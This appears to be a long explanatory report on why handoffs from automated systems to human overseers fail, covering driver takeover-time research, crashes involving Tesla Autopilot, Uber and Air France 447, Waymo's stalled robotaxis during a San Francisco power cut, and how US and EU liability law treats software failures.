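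The independent record must also be accurate. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment saw only correct statements, but in a separate test without people, the monitoring program detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The program can at least report that it lacks the evidence to judge an action, instead of treating the action as safe, whereas the valve light at Three Mile Island had no way to show that the valve's position was unknown.

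## Why do handoffs from machine to person go wrong?

A handoff is the transfer of control or a decision between a machine and a person. To hand over to a person, a machine has to detect that it has reached its limit and warn them. The person then has to look, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. Even a well-trained overseer with an accurate display can't help if there isn't enough time for all of these steps.

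### Seconds and metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (about 108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. If its speed is v, the driver takes r seconds to start braking, and the brakes slow the car by a metres a second every second, then:

distance needed = vr + v² / 2a

For hard braking on a dry road, a is about 8, so the car needs 56 metres to stop once the driver brakes. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond travels another 81 metres before braking. The total is 137 metres, so the warning has to come at least 4.6 seconds before the car would reach the lorry.

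A handoff one second before impact leaves the driver 30 metres to stop. Even a driver who braked fully and immediately would hit the lorry at about 20 metres a second, two-thirds of the original speed.

### How long do drivers take?

The figure of 2.7 seconds comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from a warning, or from the event that required action, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and so had little reason to hurry.

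Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of what causes delay.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Hands-free reading or watching | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
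| Warning by sound instead of sight alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound are each based on five or fewer studies. At 30 metres a second, a driver holding a phone travels about 40 metres further before taking over.

The overall average probably makes drivers look quicker than they would be in a real emergency. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of them had practised, while a driver on the road may have to take over after months without doing so. The averages also leave out people who never responded. But nearly all the studies used simulators, and some drivers might react faster in real danger.

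Crashes depend more on the drivers who are slowest to take over than on the average driver. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which drivers under no pressure took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take back control. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe warning time.

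Newer reviews have not settled much. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) gives the same average and range as Zhang and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their results. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to a 64.7% reduction in takeover time, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that a warning shortened it by only about 0.6 seconds.

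### Fast hands

A short takeover time doesn't show that the driver has understood the situation. In 2016 Kathrin Zeeb and colleagues had 79 people take over a simulated car, some of them while writing an email, reading the news or watching a video. The distracted drivers got their hands back on the wheel as quickly as the others, but those who had been reading or watching strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane. Zeeb and colleagues suggested that getting ready to steer is almost a reflex, while distraction interferes with working out what is going on.

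A quick response can be a bad sign, because drivers respond fastest when they have the least time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with three seconds before the limit took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds took 3.04. The second group was slower but still had almost four seconds left, while the first had less than two. Several studies found that drivers who had to hurry braked or swerved dangerously.

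### Sixteen Tesla crashes

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) analysed sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. That is too little time for a driver to do much, though the interval may have been longer in some of the crashes.

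But the drivers had much longer than a second to see the danger. Where NHTSA had video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds, or 240 metres at 30 metres a second. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars' records show that all eleven had their hands on the wheel.

Besides exiting late, Autopilot had apparently not detected that it was approaching something it couldn't handle, so the drivers had to notice this themselves while the car seemed to be driving normally. Forward-collision warnings sounded in most of the crashes, but only immediately before impact.

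NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) found the same pattern in a larger group. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59, at least ten seconds before. NHTSA studied only crashes, so these figures don't show how often Tesla drivers took over in time.

People disagree about why Autopilot switched off so late. Futurism argued that the finding cast doubt on crash reports that seemed to clear Autopilot, and some critics suspected that Tesla had designed the system to switch off so that the company could deny responsibility. NHTSA drew no conclusion about motive. The record would look the same if the system recognised obstacles only at the last moment. Switching off would also do little to hide a crash, because Tesla says its safety statistics count any crash within five seconds of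 Autopilot's deactivation, and NHTSA's reporting rule covers crashes within 30 seconds. These points make the suspicion less plausible but don't disprove it.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. About a second later, one of the two co-pilots announced that he had the controls, which was an excellent handoff by the measure used in the driving studies.

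France's air accident investigators, the BEA, described what happened next in their 2012 final report. The co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling back as the aircraft fell. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

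The crew had plenty of time, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood the aircraft had stalled. If they had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they had been, the aircraft would have continued to fly normally.

They had little to help them work this out. They could tell from the autopilot's disconnection that they were now flying, but not what had gone wrong. The captain was on a rest break and came back about a minute and a half later, when the aircraft was already falling. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, because the computer treated the readings as invalid. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The crew's lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and perhaps some fading of their skills, made a correct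 diagnosis even less likely.

### The USS John S. McCain

People can also fail to notice that a handoff has happened. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker in the busy Singapore Strait. The helmsman was controlling both steering and speed. According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the commanding officer ordered a second sailor at the next console to take over the throttles while the helmsman kept the steering.

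While transferring throttle control to another console, the sailors accidentally transferred the steering too. The helmsman found the wheel no longer worked and thought the ship had lost steering. But *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that steering was available from the other console the whole time. The sailors had also separated the controls for the left and right engines without realising it, so the two sides pushed unequally. The ship turned left in front of the tanker, and ten sailors died in the collision.

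The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* explains that the steering system was in a backup manual mode, which let someone at one console take control without agreement from anyone at the other. The normal mode guarded against this. According to findings reprinted in PassageMaker, a boating magazine, the touch screens' design made operator mistakes more likely, and the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control. The sailors were also badly short of sleep.

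Here the software moved control from one person to another, but a machine can also hand control to a person with as little notice. Turning a Tesla's steering wheel hard enough cancelled Autopilot's steering but left cruise control on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. In its 2024 analysis, NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have done this by accident or without realising it. In 43 of them, the crash happened less than five seconds later.

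### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, with one operator on board to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the car hit her.

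| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | It reclassified her as an unknown object and as a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | It determined that a collision was imminent |
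| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 seconds | The system sounded an alert |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour, and she died.

A car at 45 miles an hour covers roughly 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. By the formula above, a driver who took 2.7 seconds to respond could have stopped in about 80 metres. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

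Uber had programmed the system to hold back from emergency action for one second after determining that a collision was imminent, and the system gave no warning during that second. Uber added the delay to avoid violent braking when the system had mistaken something harmless for a hazard. Even after the delay, Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that would only soften an unavoidable impact, and relied on the operator to act instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests.

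A camera in the car recorded the operator, who glanced away for long periods throughout the trip, but Uber rarely checked such recordings. It had also recently removed a second operator from each car. The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that she had stopped watching the system because it nearly always worked. She was still the main safeguard against the mistakes its developers expected it to make.

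### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car can send a question to a remote assistant, who doesn't drive the car or watch it continuously. The car's software can reject the assistant's answer. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

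This is enough only if the cars rarely need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and the requests piled up.

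According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's public utilities regulator, the cars coped fairly well until about 5 p.m., when their requests for human help rose far above the usual level. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary traffic caused some of these stops.

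SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. The report also describes effects on the city that Waymo said little about. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff who phoned Waymo about stuck cars were once on hold for 53 minutes.

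Such a queue can build up quickly. If all 829 cars sent a request in the same minute, and 70 assistants took 30 seconds over each answer, the last car would wait roughly six minutes. During a long power cut, cars also keep reaching new dark signals. If requests arrive even slightly faster than the assistants can answer them, the wait keeps growing until some cars leave the road or stop sending requests.

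In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Smith suggests that handling a queue of requests badly can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. For example, if staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they could reach the car at the front of a jam last.

It is hard to say how thinly Waymo spreads its assistants in normal conditions. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered questions from Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often its assistants step in.

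Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the jams looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He seems right about the individual cars, which stopped and sent requests for help as designed. But Waymo had designed this safeguard for cars that had problems independently of each other, and the power cut caused the same problem in hundreds of cars at once.

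### Earlier warnings

The obvious remedy is to give people more time, and Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors. Reviews they cite suggest that a fully distracted driver needs at least about seven seconds and that ten seems adequate. At 30 metres a second, a ten-second warning requires the car to recognise a problem 300 metres away. At half that speed, the same distance gives 20 seconds, so a car that slows down while warning the driver can make up for weaker sensors.

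But a machine can't give an early warning of a problem it hasn't recognised. Uber's system tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross the car's path. Designers could make a system warn whenever it was unsure, but the frequent false warnings would cause alarm fatigue. Uber's one-second delay was meant to avoid false alarms, and it used up most of the time left.

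### Monitoring the driver

Another remedy is to make sure the person is ready before a handoff. Tesla's cars checked for hands on the wheel, but NHTSA found in a 2024 analysis that drivers had crashed despite meeting the company's requirements for engagement. Tesla recalled its cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks. The following April, after further crashes, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the changes were enough.

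Tracking a driver's eyes with cameras is a better test of attention than checking for hands on the wheel. Such cameras would probably have caught Uber's operator not paying attention within minutes if a person or program had been checking the images. After the crash, Uber began monitoring operators in real time and put a second operator back in the car.

Watching the road isn't always enough either. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues reported on 76 people who supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Near the end of the drive, the car failed to avoid a stationary object in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of them still hit the object. Many had seen it, and a camera would have rated them as attentive, but they expected the car to avoid it.

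### Stopping without help

A machine that can reach a safe state by itself doesn't need anyone to respond within seconds. A car can do this by pulling over, but an aircraft has to keep flying and a destroyer needs a long distance to stop.

Even for a car, the stopping place matters. Smith argues that a stop in a live traffic lane shouldn't count as safe, and has pressed for the industry's definitions to include a minimum standard. Those definitions distinguish "level 4" automation, which can reach a safe state without a person, from "level 3", which may need a person to take over. Smith thinks level 3 may be the more accurate label for a robotaxi that just pauses in traffic until an assistant answers.

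Waymo has responded mainly by reducing how often its cars request help. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company said at a March hearing that it could now notify its fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars could cross dark intersections without contacting an assistant. It has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. These changes should prevent a repeat of the same jam, but a flood, an earthquake or a large crowd could disrupt many cars in some other way. Robotaxis contributed to gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, though not necessarily because of a backlog of requests. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that the mayor called for statewide standards for major events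 and emergencies.

Smith also points out that a power cut could take down the wireless networks the cars use to reach their assistants. Hiring more assistants would not help then, and each car would have to get itself out of the traffic.

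## Who should pay when software fails, if failure cannot be prevented?

When software fails in the United States and the person watching it doesn't catch the failure, the cost has usually fallen on the victim or the customer, and only rarely on the company that wrote the program.

### Why developers have rarely paid

Tort law lets people sue for compensation when others wrongfully harm them, but software companies have had several ways to avoid liability, one of which is the contract. Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025), in *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, explain that customers usually give up their claims when they accept the terms, so the vendor owes them at most what they paid.

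American courts have also tended to treat software as a service. Someone hurt by a product such as a ladder can sue under strict liability, and must prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Someone suing over a service has to prove negligence, or a lack of reasonable care. Biczók and colleagues note that a few recent rulings have treated apps, including Lyft's, as products. Courts usually judge software inside a physical machine as part of the machine, so most of the important cases involve cars.

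Negligence is hard to prove because, as Choi points out in *Software as a Profession*, legal scholars have not agreed on what reasonable care means for a programmer. Most software failures also cause people to lose money or time without injuring anyone, and tort law rarely compensates for those losses.

### The trouble with asking who should have prevented it

In *Crashworthy Code*, Choi argues that the law will make no progress as long as liability depends on whether a company should have prevented its code from crashing.

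The trouble with negligence is hindsight. Courts often weigh a precaution with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a fault has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident, so the expected loss is $5 million. Before the accident, nobody knows which piece of code contains the fault. If 20,000 pieces look equally suspicious and each costs $1,000 to check, checking them all costs $20 million, which is more than the expected loss. The company would look obviously negligent if B included only the $1,000 check that would have found the fault.

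This example assumes that the search would find only one fault, and a search that found several would be worth more. AI models have also made searching much cheaper since Choi wrote, so a company that skips such a search today has a weaker excuse.

Under strict liability, a company pays whenever its product is defective, however careful it was. The usual argument for this, according to Jotwell's review, is that companies can avoid accidents most cheaply and can spread the cost among their customers. Choi replies that damages for crashes nobody can prevent will delay useful machines without improving the code.

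Others would give developers immunity. Before the year 2000, Congress limited lawsuits over date faults because fear of liability was keeping experts away from repair work. But immunity leaves injured people without compensation and gives companies less reason to limit the damage.

In *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, Smith (2017) is less worried about the existing law and expects makers of automated cars to pay "a bigger slice of a smaller pie". Suppose crashes cost $100 billion a year and carmakers pay 5%. If automation halves the total and carmakers pay 60%, their bill rises from $5 billion to $30 billion, while everyone else's falls from $95 billion to $20 billion. Carmakers could recover the increase through their prices if they could predict it. Smith therefore separates the size of the bill from uncertainty about it, because uncertainty can also delay a product or raise its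 price.

Choi's claim that damages won't improve software also seems too strong. Aviation's experience suggests that enough money and effort can produce code that does what its designers intended, and the threat of damages might persuade other industries to spend more.

### Larsen v. General Motors

Choi's alternative comes from car accidents. In 1964 Erling Larsen was in a head-on collision in a Chevrolet Corvair, and the impact drove the steering column into his head. He claimed that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. General Motors replied that it had no duty to design for crashes because nobody buys a car to crash it. Another federal appeals court had accepted the same argument from the company in 1966.

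In 1968 the Eighth Circuit rejected the argument that carmakers have no duty to design for collisions. The court reasoned that collisions are a foreseeable part of driving, so a manufacturer must take reasonable care not to make them needlessly harmful. The manufacturer owes compensation only for the extra injury. If a collision would have broken the driver's arm in any car, but a badly designed steering column also fractured the driver's skull, the manufacturer pays only for the skull fracture.

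This duty became known as crashworthiness. Choi would apply it to software that controls physical machines. Companies would have to use known methods of fault tolerance, which limit harm after a fault takes effect, but they would not have to prevent every software crash. A court would look at what happened from the start of the software crash to its end.

The Therac radiation machines are good evidence for this approach, because they shared a programming fault that killed people only in the model that relied on software for safety.

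### Five precautions on an infusion pump

Suppose an infusion pump is giving a patient morphine from a 50-millilitre syringe at 2 millilitres an hour when its main program freezes with the motor at full speed, 1,000 millilitres an hour. Without any protection, the syringe would empty in three minutes. A court could look for several precautions.

| Precaution | How it works on the pump | What it can miss |
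|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | A separate timer cuts the motor's power unless the main program resets it every half-second | A program that keeps running but calculates the wrong rate |
| Simple backup controller | A second chip counts the motor's turns and stops it above a set limit | A wrong rate below the limit |
| Isolation | The display and network programs cannot change the memory that holds the rate | A fault in the program that sets the rate |
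| Staged release | The manufacturer sends an update to 1% of pumps before the rest | A fault that rarely shows itself |
| Safe shutdown | The pump stops, clamps the tube and sounds an alarm that has its own battery | A patient who can't do without the drug |

With the watchdog, the patient would receive about 0.14 millilitres too much, roughly four minutes' supply. Experts for either side could check this by deliberately freezing the program and measuring the dose delivered. The main attraction of Choi's proposal is that they would not have to find the line of code that caused the freeze.

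Staged release works best against faults that appear quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers as soon as they read it, so sending it to 1% of computers first would have exposed the problem within minutes. But if a fault appears about once in 10,000 days of use, a week's trial on 500 pumps has only a 30% chance of revealing it.

### What fault tolerance can't do

The same pump might be giving noradrenaline, a drug that maintains blood pressure in patients in shock. The drug wears off within minutes, so stopping the pump could kill the patient. It would be safer to continue at the last rate the backup had checked and call a nurse. The right response depends on the drug, so someone has to foresee the difference and write it into the requirements.

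Precautions also contain faults. Intrado's backup centre had the same limited counter as its main one, and Amazon's extra Enactors, which were meant to prevent outages, helped cause one. A watchdog that triggers by mistake will stop a healthy pump. If a backup fails, the court has to ask whether the company built it carefully enough, which is the question Choi wanted to avoid. But a backup of a few hundred lines is much easier to test, or even to prove correct, than the program it protects, so the court can answer that question more easily for the backup than for the program.

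Choi's approach works better for machines that can injure people than for programs that make decisions about them. Michigan's benefit-fraud system accused thousands of innocent people without crashing, so a watchdog would have detected no fault. The approach also leaves some victims without compensation. If a pump has every sensible precaution and still injures someone, its manufacturer would owe nothing under Choi's approach but might have to pay under strict liability.

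### The dispute over Toyota's throttle

Choi's rule makes a case easier to prove, but the victim still has to show that the software failed. In September 2007 Jean Bookout lost control of a 2005 Toyota Camry in Oklahoma. Bookout was badly hurt and the passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. In October 2013 a jury held Toyota responsible and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

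Michael Barr, the plaintiffs' software expert, had studied Toyota's code and testified that a part of it, called Task X at the trial, had probably stopped. Task X ran many times a second and, among other jobs, used the position of the accelerator pedal to calculate how far to open the throttle. The computer kept a list of which tasks were active, with one bit for each task. According to Barr, nothing protected this list from corruption, so a single changed bit could stop Task X and leave the throttle open.

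The car did have some fault tolerance. If the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X had stopped, a second processor would detect the mismatch, close the throttle to idle about 0.2 seconds later, and stall the engine about three seconds after that. But a driver who was already braking when Task X stopped would have to let go of the brake to trigger this check, and few people would do that in a runaway car.

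Toyota blamed the driver for pressing the wrong pedal. NASA engineers had examined the electronics for the US road safety regulator in 2010 and 2011 and found no electronic cause for large unintended throttle openings, though they could not rule one out. A software consultant who later reviewed the trial record called Barr's account of the accident "not credible" and unsupported by the evidence. The consultant had not seen Toyota's code, and several carmakers later hired the consultant's company.

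Barr made a better case that the software could have opened the throttle than that it did so that day. A corrupted bit disappears when the computer loses power, so there was nothing left to examine. Under Choi's approach, the jury could have asked whether the second processor should have closed the throttle without waiting for the driver's foot to move, and it would not have needed to know what corrupted the bit. But it would still have had to decide between a software failure and the wrong pedal, because comparing the throttle with the pedal can't reveal that the driver meant to brake.

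Better records would help with this. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) takes its name from an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the nature of an accident. Casey argues that automated vehicles record enough for investigators to reconstruct a crash moment by moment without reading millions of lines of code. A reliable record of both pedals and the throttle could have settled much of the Toyota dispute. But companies usually hold these records and may not hand them over willingly.

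### Treating developers like doctors

Choi also proposes judging developers by the rules for professional malpractice. A surgeon whose patient dies is liable only if the surgeon failed to do what competent surgeons accept as proper, and the law allows for more than one proper method. Choi thinks this suits software because society depends on it, its failures can be serious, and experts disagree about how to write it.

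One of Choi's examples is an app that Iowa's Democratic Party used to report votes in its 2020 caucuses. A small company built it in less than two months for $63,000, and no outsider tested it. On caucus night, the app crashed, locked out users and reported wrong counts. The company's chief executive defended the work as proportionate because the app was "basically a calculator". A court would find it hard to say how many faults such an app may reasonably contain, but experienced developers could more easily say whether anyone competent would have let a state rely on it without an independent test.

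But relying on custom protects a trade whose members all skip the same precautions. Biczók and colleagues say that software firms often skip known good practices to save time and money. In a 1932 case about two barges that sank in a storm while tugboats were towing them, Hand held the tugs' owner liable for not providing working radios, even though most owners didn't provide them. Courts trust doctors' customs partly because doctors need long training and a licence. Anyone can write software, and the profession's main code of ethics, which the Association for Computing Machinery revised in 2018, has no comparable force.

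In the 2024 article *AI Malpractice*, Choi suggests holding AI developers strictly liable for the time being, partly because society did not yet depend on their services. Later, Choi suggests, a malpractice standard should apply to work on which experts still disagree.

### When the only loss is money

Crashworthiness and ordinary negligence would not have helped most victims of the CrowdStrike outage, because American law recognises no general duty to avoid accidentally causing purely economic losses. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) compares the outage with NotPetya, a 2017 attack in which Russian hackers hid malicious code in a Ukrainian company's accounting software. Each cost around $10 billion.

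Most American proposals for reform would make companies pay only when an attacker exploits a vulnerability. Musser points out that the Ukrainian company might then owe damages, even though it could hardly have resisted a state's hackers, while CrowdStrike would owe nothing for releasing a bad update to everyone at once. Such a rule would also encourage companies to rush out fixes for minor vulnerabilities, even if the fixes contained other faults.

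Musser would instead limit who can sue. Developers would owe a professional's duty of care to their customers and others in a similarly close relationship. An airline that bought security software could sue the software company over its grounded flights, but a passenger who missed a job interview could not. Some limit like this is necessary, because the $10 billion loss was about three times CrowdStrike's revenue in the year before the outage.

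These customers already have contracts that cap what they can claim, so Musser's duty would achieve little unless the law also restricted the caps, much as professional rules largely stop American lawyers from limiting their liability to clients in advance. Even now, caps may not hold in the worst cases. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta Air Lines to pursue a claim of gross negligence against CrowdStrike.

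Biczók and colleagues propose combining liability with insurance. Vendors that passed an independent audit would have their liability waived or capped, and insurers would charge careless companies more. This could make costs more predictable, which was Smith's concern, but auditors don't yet have the reliable measure of software quality they would need.

### The moral crumple zone

When software fails under human supervision, the supervisor may get the blame before anyone examines the company. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island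 and the pilots of Air France 447.

The aftermath of Uber's crash in Tempe fits this pattern. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, which had removed the second operator and programmed the one-second delay. They charged the remaining operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had been looking at a phone, so some of the blame was fair. Uber settled with the victim's family, but no criminal court examined its decisions to rely on one person as the main safeguard.

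Crootof and colleagues add that liability can reward late handoffs. If a car's software detects danger five seconds before impact, handing over immediately gives the driver some chance of avoiding the crash. Waiting until one second is left gives the driver almost no chance, but the driver is still in control when the car hits. If courts blame whoever was in control at that moment, the company saves money when the software waits. The company need not intend this, since it may just have no financial reason to fix a system that hands over too late.

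### Benavides v. Tesla

A crash near Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 led to the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Tesla's Autopilot. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on while pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles an hour when Autopilot would have kept to 45. He dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

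The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out facts that neither side seriously disputed. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not sound a warning or brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert. The car covered 46 metres in that time, and even a driver who braked fully and at once would have needed about 48 metres to stop.

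McGee could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or for about 11 seconds, and admitted that stopping at signs was the driver's job. But Tesla's manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and other limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months of owning the car, and often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again.

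In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation came to $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

The late handoff did not protect Tesla here. The plaintiffs focused on decisions Tesla made long before the crash, such as where drivers could use Autopilot and how it checked their attention. If other juries also focus on such decisions, companies will gain little from handing over control at the last second.

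The verdict is less reassuring about the moral crumple zone. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that the victims were bystanders, whereas most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's driver. Most states give nothing to a plaintiff who was mainly at fault. If McGee had died and his family had sued, his 67% share of the fault would have left them with no compensation in those states.

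The jury reached its verdict under ordinary product liability law, without Choi's new duty and without identifying a faulty line of code. This supports Smith's view that existing law can handle such cases, though the verdict took more than six years. The plaintiffs also had trouble getting the car's data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge penalised Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had said did not exist.

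The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects to requiring carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Hand took the opposite view in the tugboat case. The appeal was still pending in August.

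### Europe's new rules

The European Union has chosen strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Biczók and colleagues note that it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Victims must prove that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so a harmless fault does not count.

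The directive removes several of the defences that American companies rely on. A company can't use its contract to escape liability for injuries, and it stays responsible for faults that its later updates introduce and for failing to supply necessary security updates. Courts can order it to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the victim has shown that this is likely. The company then has to disprove it. This presumption could decide a dispute like the one over the Camry.

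Companies keep one defence that bears on Choi's argument. They can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. How hard the company looked does not matter, so the defence may become harder to use as AI models get better at finding old faults.

Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. They can't claim for purely economic losses, so an airline whose computers crashed would still depend on its contract to recover such losses. The EU had planned a separate directive on liability for AI, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

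Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December. If a country is late, victims there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and have to sue under the older national rules. Those rules also continue to cover products sold before 9 December. Two identical infusion pumps could therefore come under different laws if a hospital bought one in November and the other in January, unless an update substantially changes the older pump and brings it under the new law.

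## What would make human oversight work, and does the law ask for it?

Most liability rules apply only after a machine has hurt somebody. Other laws influence beforehand whether a person takes part in the machine's decisions. Crootof and colleagues call these laws the "law of the loop". They found many of them, in fields from medicine to stock trading, but very few that define the person's role.

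### How the law brings people in and keeps them out

Some laws require a person to take part in decisions made with software. When a government agency in Colorado uses facial recognition to make a decision with legal effects, a trained person with the authority to change the decision must review it. Older laws that weren't written with software in mind can have the same effect. Only certain professionals may prescribe drugs in the United States, so when a program recommends a drug, one of them must still prescribe it.

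Other laws encourage developers to include a person by exempting them from stricter rules if they do. Diagnostic software normally counts as a medical device, and US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review takes time and money. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that only advises a health professional who can review the reasons for its advice. When Duke University built Sepsis Watch, which alerts staff to patients at risk of sepsis, the team worked with regulators to make sure it qualified. The exemption depends on what the developer intends, so it can apply even if busy doctors never check the reasons.

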